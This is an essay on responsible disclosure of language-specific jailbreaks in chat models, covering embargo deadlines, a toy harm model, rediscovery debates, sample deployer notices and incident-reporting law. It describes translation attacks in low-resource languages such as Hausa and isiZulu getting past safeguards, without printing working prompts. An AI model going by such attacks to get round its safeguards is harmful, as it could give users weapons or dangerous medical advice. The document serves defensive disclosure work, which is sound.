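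Project Zero now makes an announcement within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). It names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The announcement is meant to alert companies that build on the product, because they are often slow to pass a fix on to their users. A researcher could do the same for a chat model by announcing a report about its safeguards without naming the language.

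Other parts of the policy fit chat models less well. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the extra 30 days help only deployers that are still using an older version. Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, because they usually have to combine each one with others and do substantial work to exploit it. But a translated request may work as soon as someone pastes it into a chat window, and Project Zero notes that attackers prefer to wait for published bugs that need little further work. When a deadline passes on a jailbreak that yields weapons information, the researcher can reveal that the problem exists but should still withhold the inputs.

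### A simple model of the harm

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Suppose a weakness causes *a* units of harm per week before publication and *b* per week afterwards, until the developer fixes it. The fix comes in week *P* if nobody publishes, or *Q* weeks after publication if that is sooner.

A new, specific jailbreak might have *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, because few people know it and publication would spread it widely. The developer would fix it in 8 weeks if left alone and in 4 weeks under public pressure. A well-known kind of weakness, such as plain translation into another language, might have *a* = 4 and *b* = 5. The developer would fix it in 26 weeks if left alone and in 10 weeks after publication.

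| Rule | New jailbreak: total harm | Known kind of weakness: total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 40 | 50 |
| 13-week deadline | 8 | 102 |
| Wait for the fix | 8 | 104 |

For the new jailbreak, publishing at once would cut the time to a fix from 8 weeks to 4 but make each of those weeks ten times as harmful, for a total harm of 4 × 10 = 40. Setting a 13-week deadline or waiting for the fix would each result in a total harm of 8 × 1 = 8, because the developer would finish before the deadline.

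For the known weakness, publication raises the weekly harm only slightly, from 4 to 5, and shortens its duration from 26 weeks to 10, for a total of 10 × 5 = 50. Waiting results in a total of 26 × 4 = 104. The deadline is almost as bad, because it allows 13 weeks of harm at the lower rate and then 10 at the higher one, for a total of (13 × 4) + (10 × 5) = 102.

In general, publishing at once does less harm than waiting if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it increases the weekly harm (*b*/*a* < *P*/*Q*). For the new jailbreak, publication multiplies the weekly harm by 10 and makes the fix only twice as fast, so waiting does less harm. For the known weakness, publication multiplies the weekly harm by 1.25 and makes the fix 2.6 times as fast, so publishing at once does less harm. The consent rule gives the same totals as waiting if the developer agrees to publication when it finishes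 the fix.

Under these assumptions, a deadline that passes without a fix is never better than both alternatives, and a short one can be worse than both. With a 4-week deadline, the harm from the new jailbreak would be 44, because the researcher would publish 4 weeks before the developer could fix it.

Deadlines have benefits that the model doesn't include. For example, a deadline can change the developer's behaviour before it expires. If the 13-week deadline prompted a fix for the known weakness in week 12, the harm would be 48, slightly less than from publishing immediately. Project Zero relies mainly on this effect.

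A deadline also helps a researcher who does not know what the developer will do. Suppose the developer is equally likely to fix the new jailbreak in 8 weeks or to leave it for two years unless somebody publishes. The expected harm is 40 if the researcher publishes at once, 56 if the researcher waits for a fix, and 30.5 if the researcher sets the 13-week deadline. The deadline results in the least expected harm because it gives a diligent developer time to finish and limits how long a negligent one can leave the jailbreak unfixed.

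The harm could also fall after publication. If Swahili speakers receive bad self-harm advice and publication leads organisations to stop offering the model, *b* may be lower than *a*. If it is, immediate publication is the best choice for any values of *P* and *Q*. The harm falls only if the warning reaches the people at risk.

Nobody has published measurements of these four quantities for a language-specific jailbreak. Developers could estimate some of them. They already know when their fixes went out, and with a classifier that works in Hausa, they could count harmful answers in that language each week before and after a publication. Estimating *Q* is harder, since a developer that fixes a weakness after publication cannot show how long the fix would have taken without it. Even with good counts, developers would still have to decide how to compare one usable answer about nerve agents with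 a thousand pieces of poor medical advice.

### When the developer does not reply or refuses to act

Setting a publication date in the first message lets a researcher publish even if the developer never answers, whereas a promise to wait for a fix or for consent could delay publication indefinitely. Before publishing, it is worth resending the report through another channel, in case nobody read it, and repeating the test, in case the developer fixed the weakness without replying.

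If a vendor says it will not fix a reported flaw, Google Project Zero publishes the report immediately, reasoning that the vendor no longer treats the flaw as a security problem. The team says it rarely disagrees with vendors about severity. Disagreement about jailbreaks is much more common, and a developer may reject a report only because its bounty program excludes jailbreaks. After such a rejection, the researcher can reasonably publish the unsafe rates and, for most subjects, the language. But weapons instructions are just as dangerous when a developer calls the report out of scope, so that reply is not a reason to publish working inputs.

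### When several developers are affected

Suppose three companies' models can be jailbroken in Hausa and one company fixes its model in the third week. If the researcher publishes then, readers can try the jailbreak on the other two models. If the researcher waits until all three have finished, the slowest company decides when the public learns of the problem. It is better to notify all three on the same day and give them the same deadline. The company that finishes early can announce better multilingual safeguards without naming Hausa.

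Google's Project Zero extended its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers, and disclosure took 216 days. It has granted only ten such extensions in about 2,100 cases. A researcher could follow Project Zero's rule for grace periods and grant an extension only to a developer that commits to a date for releasing a fix.

### When the developer retires the model

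A developer may withdraw a hosted model on day 60 of a 90-day embargo. This removes the vulnerable model from the service, but its replacement may fail in the same way. The researcher should test the replacement with the original requests and some new ones.

If the jailbreak also works on the new model, the original deadline should stand. Otherwise a developer that replaces its models every few months could postpone publication indefinitely. Project Zero treats incomplete fixes similarly, adding them to the existing report without starting a new 90-day period. If the jailbreak doesn't work on the new model, the researcher has little reason to wait after checking that no deployer still offers the old one.

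Retiring a model also prevents anyone from confirming the original result. A researcher who hears that a model is about to be retired should ask a second tester to repeat the most important requests first.

### When someone else publishes first

Before abandoning an embargo, the researcher should check which details are already public. A post saying that a model is "easy to trick in African languages" does not reveal that the weakness is in Hausa or that it appears only in long conversations.

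The Linux vulnerability Dirty Frag shows what can go wrong after a leak. According to Joshua Peisach (2026), in a post to the kernel developers' mailing list, someone had reportedly broken the embargo, so everyone involved agreed to release the details. The disclosure then appeared on GitHub and on its own web domain while no patch existed. Peisach objected that this brought a much larger audience to a flaw few people had known about.

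If details of a jailbreak leak, the researcher should tell the developer the same day and publish whatever users need to protect themselves, without adding details the leak left out. If people are already using the jailbreak, Project Zero's seven-day limit is a better guide than its 90-day one.

### When anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, so the publication date should depend on how long deployers need to add a filter or install a new version.

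Linux kernel developers face a similar problem, since their code is public and runs on machines they do not control. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* lets a reporter or an affected company delay the release of a finished fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and wide distribution. A week or two would also be a reasonable delay before publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model, starting when deployers receive a better version or a usable filter. If the developer offers neither, the researcher can start the period when the larger deployers receive the warning.

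### The 2026 argument about rediscovery

People who set an embargo assume that nobody else will find the flaw before it ends. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the open-source project OpenStack, questioned this assumption on a security mailing list, as researchers with AI tools were flooding his projects with reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find these bugs again, and to stop handling them under embargo.

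Several maintainers agreed. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) argued that a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so people should treat a bug found this way as already public. Another participant had seen independent groups report the same bug during an embargo. Greg KH (2026), a senior Linux kernel maintainer, was seeing duplicate reports within a few days. Alan Coopersmith (2026) later pointed out that the maintainers of several domain name system programs seemed to have reached the same view.

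The kernel developers then changed their rules. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed treating every security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public. Willy Tarreau (2026), who was revising the documentation, called this "only 99.9% true". He had seen up to three reports of one bug within two days, but he knew from experience that skill and luck affect what these tools find. In the documentation, the developers now tell reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public, but to offer any reproducer (the steps or code that trigger the bug) to the maintainers privately instead of posting it.

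Others thought the maintainers were giving up too much. Greg Dahlman (2026) asked how much a discovery had cost, because a bug that a small model finds on a desktop computer is easier to find again than one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing. He also argued that abandoning embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without producing fixes any faster. Peisach replied to Torvalds that a bug anyone could find is still different from a known bug, because someone has to look for it.

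A researcher posting as ROI AI (2026) had sent about a dozen reports to one project without hearing that any was a duplicate, and so saw little evidence that duplicates were common. The maintainers' observations are stronger evidence because they see everyone's reports. The same researcher later complained that OpenStack had made one of the reports public, and wrote that they would not have sent it if they had known. A project that publishes reports immediately may therefore receive fewer of them.

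Some participants also worried that AI companies train on users' conversations, so a bug discussed with a model might appear in its answers to other people. Stanley later passed on a colleague's estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. That is longer than his projects' 90-day maximum, so this route is not much of a concern during a normal embargo. The estimate does not affect the main argument, because two people can find the same bug with the same model even if the company trains on neither conversation.

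### Whether language weaknesses are as easy to rediscover

Finding a language weakness may not require special tools. Millions of people speak both Swahili and English, and any of them could get an answer in Swahili that the model would refuse to give in English. In that respect, language weaknesses look even easier to rediscover than kernel bugs.

A person who receives a dangerous answer may not recognise it as one. Someone who asks in Swahili whether a plant is safe to eat will probably not repeat the question in English, and may never learn that the answer was wrong. Nobody knows whether a Hausa speaker's weekly chance of noticing that a model's safeguards are weaker in Hausa is closer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Suppose 10,000 people use the model in Hausa each week. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, somebody will almost certainly notice during a 13-week embargo. If it is 1 in a million,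 the probability that anyone notices is only about 12%.

People who search deliberately are more likely to find the weakness. An attacker can leave an AI agent to test a set of harmful requests in every language on a list. Weaknesses that can be found by plain translation are therefore much like the bugs that worry the kernel developers, while those that take a fluent speaker's skill to find are closer to Tarreau's exception.

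The maintainers also have better evidence about rediscovery than AI developers do. They know it is common because several people report the same bug to them. Few people report language weaknesses, and many companies have no channel for such reports, so a lack of duplicates would not show that an embargo was working. Developers could learn more by checking their logs for other accounts that used the same method before the finding became public.

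Some of the maintainers' reasons for going public have little to do with rediscovery. Stanley wrote that his team was struggling to manage so many private reports, which was causing accidental leaks, and that publication would let more volunteers help with repairs. Volunteers cannot repair a hosted chat model, because only its developer can retrain it or change its filters. Hausa speakers could offer translations and check answers, but the developer could also hire them under an embargo.

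Rediscovery still makes a long embargo harder to justify. In the illustration of the new jailbreak, rediscovery would raise *a*, the weekly harm before publication. Waiting is better than publishing at once while *a* is below 5, half the weekly harm after publication. Above 5, publishing at once does less harm, even though most people still haven't heard of the jailbreak.

The Linux kernel's compromise, in which the researcher reports the problem publicly but gives the working inputs only to the developer, suits many language weaknesses that are easy to find. It is less suitable when plain requests in Hausa yield weapons information, because naming the language would tell others how to reproduce the jailbreak. An embargo of a few weeks is then better than immediate publication or the full 90 days. The developer can probably block the reported technique in that time, and other people may find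 it if the embargo lasts much longer.

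## Whom to warn, and how

A researcher can warn people about a jailbreak while keeping its details private for a few weeks. The warning can describe what to guard against, leaving the steps for reproducing the failure to a technical report for the engineers who will repair it. Similarly, a manufacturer recalling a faulty heater gives owners the model number and tells them to unplug it, without explaining how to make it catch fire.

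A researcher can check each sentence of a draft warning by asking whether it would help a reader avoid harm and whether it would help someone cause harm. For example, the warning can mention that a model gives unreliable medical advice in isiZulu, but details about which phrasing worked best belong in the technical report.

### What each audience needs

People who speak the language may get harmful answers without looking for them. They need to know which product is affected, which subjects not to ask it about, where else to get help and how recent the information is. A notice for Swahili speakers might tell them not to rely on a named assistant for advice about medicines, poisonous plants or suicidal thoughts, and give the number of a local clinic or crisis line. It should avoid the word "jailbreak", which suggests that only people who misuse the assistant are at risk.

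Test results can easily mislead these readers. If a model gives harmful answers to 35% of harmful test requests, some people will conclude that a third of everything it tells them is dangerous. Knowing which subjects to avoid is more useful to them than knowing the percentage.

Researchers can rarely reach speakers of the affected language directly, but a deployer can display a message in its product, and clinics, schools and radio stations can reach people who use the model elsewhere. Deployers need more detail than their users because they can change the product. The developer usually knows which companies use its hosted model, so the researcher can ask the developer to forward the notice to them.

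Other developers need enough information to run their own test: the language and script, the subject, the general technique, and whether the failure appeared in single requests or long conversations. If the researcher hasn't tested a developer's model, the notice should make that clear. Otherwise the developer may read it as a claim that their model is vulnerable and spend the first week disputing it.

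A health ministry that runs an isiZulu advice line is a deployer and needs the same notice as any other. Most language weaknesses don't need to go to a security agency. When one does, security officials have to decide whether the developer's response is enough. CNAS points out that a government can also protect the likely targets, for example by helping to secure computer systems that a jailbroken model could help someone attack. Officials therefore need to know who could be hurt, what the model adds to an attacker's existing means, and what the developer is already doing. They should get this in writing with the evidence attached, since Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence about Fable 5.

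### A sample notice to a deployer

This imaginary notice uses the isiZulu results from the sample technical report above. It is for clinics whose assistants run on the affected model.

> **Safety notice: [model name and exact version], isiZulu**
>
> 20 October 2026
>
> On 14 October we found that this model gives dangerous medical advice more often in isiZulu than in English. It did so for 14 of 40 test requests in isiZulu and 1 of the same 40 in English. We chose requests likely to cause unsafe answers, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. We tested the model directly and have not tested your product.
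>
> Until the developer fixes the problem, we suggest that you:
>
> - send isiZulu questions about medicines, poisons and symptoms to a member of staff;
> - when no staff are available, show a fixed message in isiZulu with an emergency number;
> - ask an isiZulu speaker to read recent answers on these subjects, and contact anyone who may have received dangerous advice;
> - keep the assistant running in isiZulu for appointments and opening hours.
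>
> The developer has our full report. We will test the model again on 17 November and send you the result by 20 November, whatever it is. You may tell your users now. An isiZulu text for them is attached.
>
> [Name, telephone number and email address]

The researcher leaves the test requests and the model's answers out of the warning, because a clinic doesn't need them to protect patients. The researcher includes the date of the next test, because without it a clinic may keep the restrictions for years or drop them after a week without problems.

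A rough estimate can help the clinic choose a response. If its assistant receives 2,000 questions in isiZulu each week and ten are as risky as those in the test, three or four would get a dangerous answer at the test rate of 35%. Staff can handle those ten questions themselves, so the clinic has little reason to switch off the whole assistant.

### How the press covered the 2023 GPT-4 study

Journalists and other readers need to be able to judge a paper's results without studying its methods. The coverage of *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* shows which details they are likely to pick up.

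The headline of ITPro's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT* was that researchers had "made the chatbot detail how to make explosives in Scots Gaelic". The article itself was more measured. Its writer included the low English rate for comparison, explained that 79% was a combined rate for four languages, and mentioned the incomprehensible answers.

The explosives example was weaker than the headline suggests. The paper printed only the beginning of GPT-4's answer. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024), in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, sent GPT-4 the same request and got an answer that began just as alarmingly but was too vague overall to be much use to a bomb-maker. They repeated only one of the original paper's 520 requests, and a model's answers vary, so this doesn't overturn the other results, but it shows that an excerpt can reveal little about severity.

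Bowen and colleagues built a scoring method to deal with this problem. A judging model gives a refusal 0. It rates any other answer from 0 to 1 on how specific and how convincing it is, and the score is the average of the two ratings. A vague answer rated 0.25 on each measure gets 0.25, whereas a simple count of non-refusals would record it as a complete success. If a paper gives both figures, a journalist has some reason to doubt the higher one.

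But Bowen and colleagues go too far when they dismiss translation attacks as "empty". Their score measures how well an answer serves a harmful goal. An answer too vague to help a bomb-maker would score low, but an equally vague answer that encourages a distressed person to harm themselves could still be dangerous.

The 79% figure, a combined rate across languages, spread widely, often without that explanation. The Decoder gave it as the rate at which GPT-4 provided "actionable recommendations" in rare languages such as isiZulu or Scottish Gaelic. The rates for those two languages were 53% and 43%, but a reader would reasonably assume from this wording that each was 79%. In Search Engine Journal, Roger Montti called the combined rate "stunning" and wrote that the jailbreak left the model with no guardrails against dangerous advice, but he also listed the rate for every language and reported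 that the researchers had alerted OpenAI first.

The Register covered the paper on 31 January 2024, almost four months after it first appeared. Its report, which a member of a translators' forum quoted in *Leveraging MT to sabotage AI systems*, included the useful caution that some answers were nonsense and that either the model or the translation could be the cause. After such a delay, the developer may already have changed the model, so researchers should put the model version and test date next to the main result.

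Neither ITPro nor Search Engine Journal advised isiZulu or Gaelic speakers on what to do. A researcher can give journalists a short summary with that advice, the jailbreak success rate in each language beside the English rate, and a sentence on how usable the answers were. Keeping the most alarming example off the paper's first page would also help.

### Content warnings

Many papers on jailbreaks begin with a warning that they contain harmful or offensive text. This lets readers decide whether and when to read on, which may matter to someone with experience of self-harm or to a teacher choosing papers for a class.

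A content warning doesn't limit who can open the paper, so it doesn't justify printing instructions that the researcher would otherwise withhold. Hausa speakers also can't learn from it whether a product is safe for them. People who repeat the examples may omit the warning. Montti, for instance, gave no warning when describing one of the Brown paper's examples, about stealing from a shop.

Authors could make these warnings more useful by naming the subjects and the languages. Most readers will skip an untranslated example in Gaelic, but a Gaelic speaker will understand it immediately. A second warning just before the example would give that reader a chance to avoid it.

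### Objections to warning people

One objection is that a warning advertises the weakness, since even a private notice may leak. If a researcher writes to 40 deployers and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking the notice, the chance that at least one does is 55%. Researchers should therefore write every notice as if it will become public. The isiZulu notice would do little damage if it leaked, because bad medical advice is of little use to an attacker.

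The objection to warning deployers widely is much stronger when the jailbreak makes the model give out weapons information. Most of the people in danger are then not the deployers' customers, so a wide warning protects few people. The researcher should privately warn only the deployers that have to act themselves, such as those running their own copies of the model.

Another objection is that warnings stigmatise a language. ITPro's subheading described a weakness that lets "speakers of less common languages like Zulu or Scots Gaelic easily bypass" the safeguards. Wording like this makes ordinary speakers look suspicious, even though an attacker with a translation tool would not need to speak either language. It is fairer and more accurate to write that a particular company's model has weaker safeguards in isiZulu.

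Companies might also respond to a warning by withdrawing the service. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it could not identify foreign nationals, but language is much easier to detect than nationality, so a developer could block only Hausa. This would barely reduce its income but would leave people who read only Hausa without the assistant. There is too little evidence to tell how often warnings lead to this.

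Silence would leave those people at risk, so it is better to recommend the narrowest measure that works, with a review date, as in the sample notice.

A notice in English misses most of the people concerned. Someone fluent has to translate it, because an error in a machine translation of a warning about medicines could also cause harm. The researcher can then ask two or three speakers of the language who had no part in the work what they would do after reading it. If one of them would stop taking their medicine, the notice needs rewriting. A recorded version would help people who speak the language but don't read it comfortably.

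### What developers must report by law

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to report certain incidents. These duties generally begin only when someone suffers harm, so a researcher's discovery of a jailbreak in one language would not normally require a report.

In the EU, *Article 55* of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose effects could spread widely, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and to national authorities where appropriate. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, under which an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental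 rights. The duty therefore applies only once a jailbreak has led to one of these outcomes, which can be serious harm to a single person.

Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to report serious harm to someone's health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within 10. They must also report if they have good reason to suspect a link. If a Swahili speaker in Brussels is badly poisoned after following a model's advice, the developer would have to report it. It is less certain that a developer would have to report the same poisoning in Durban, because neither the Act's definition nor the code's deadlines specify where the harm must occur.

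The code can also require action before anyone is hurt. Each signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, and must update the report if new facts seriously undermine that explanation. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, may be a reason for an update. Any jailbreak that yields usable weapons information in Hausa is a near miss on a broad reading of the term, while a narrow reading also requires that somebody came close to using the information.

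On either reading, the developer may need to update the report. If it accepted the risk because its safeguards block weapons requests, but those safeguards fail in Hausa, its explanation is no longer valid. Poor medical advice in Swahili is less likely to require an update, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a much higher threshold for reporting. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The risk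 does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in a similar form.

The other critical safety incidents are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. None of these covers a user who jailbreaks a model in isiZulu. Lawmakers amended the bill to limit some types of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

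The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definitions but a shorter deadline, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Event | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds a jailbreak in isiZulu; nobody suffers harm | No incident report; possibly an updated Model Report | No report | No report |
| One user suffers serious injury after following advice in isiZulu | 15 days | No report | No report |
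| One user dies after following advice in isiZulu | 10 days | No report | No report |
| The model gives expert help in isiZulu with a chemical weapon that kills more than 50 people | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

Both states also have a 24-hour deadline for imminent risks of death or serious injury, but it applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, so a researcher's discovery of a dangerous weapons jailbreak would not trigger it.

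The state laws also leave out the small models in which researchers have found the largest language gaps. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

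### Whether the public has to be told

None of these three laws requires a developer to tell speakers of a language, or the public, about a particular weakness in that language, though others, such as consumer protection laws, might. In the EU, incident reports go to the authorities. Companies that follow the code publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards.

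California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Starting in 2027, the California Legislature requires an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), New York's summaries begin in 2028. These summaries would not be much help to a Hausa speaker deciding whether to trust an assistant today.

Deployers have slightly more to rely on. According to the European Commission, developers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on them. A clinic could ask for safety results in isiZulu, but it would still need to be warned quickly about a new weakness.

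Both state laws require a developer to list a new frontier model's supported languages when it releases the model. Neither requires the developer to publish safety results for those languages or translate the list into them. A developer could respond to a bad result in Hausa by removing Hausa from the next list without changing how the model answers. The list would be more accurate, but people would probably keep using the model in Hausa.

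The rules against misleading statements may be more useful. Both states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a researcher shows a developer that its model gives expert-level weapons help in Hausa, and the developer later claims that its weapons safeguards work in every supported language, the researcher's dated report would make it much harder for the developer to argue that it acted in good faith. In New York, a large developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

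Researchers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to both states, but officials have to review only the reports that developers submit. Under the EU code, developers also agree to look for serious incidents in research papers, press reports and social media, and to tell users and deployers about any direct reporting channels. A researcher who knows that someone has been hurt should say so in the first line of the report to the developer, because the EU code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.
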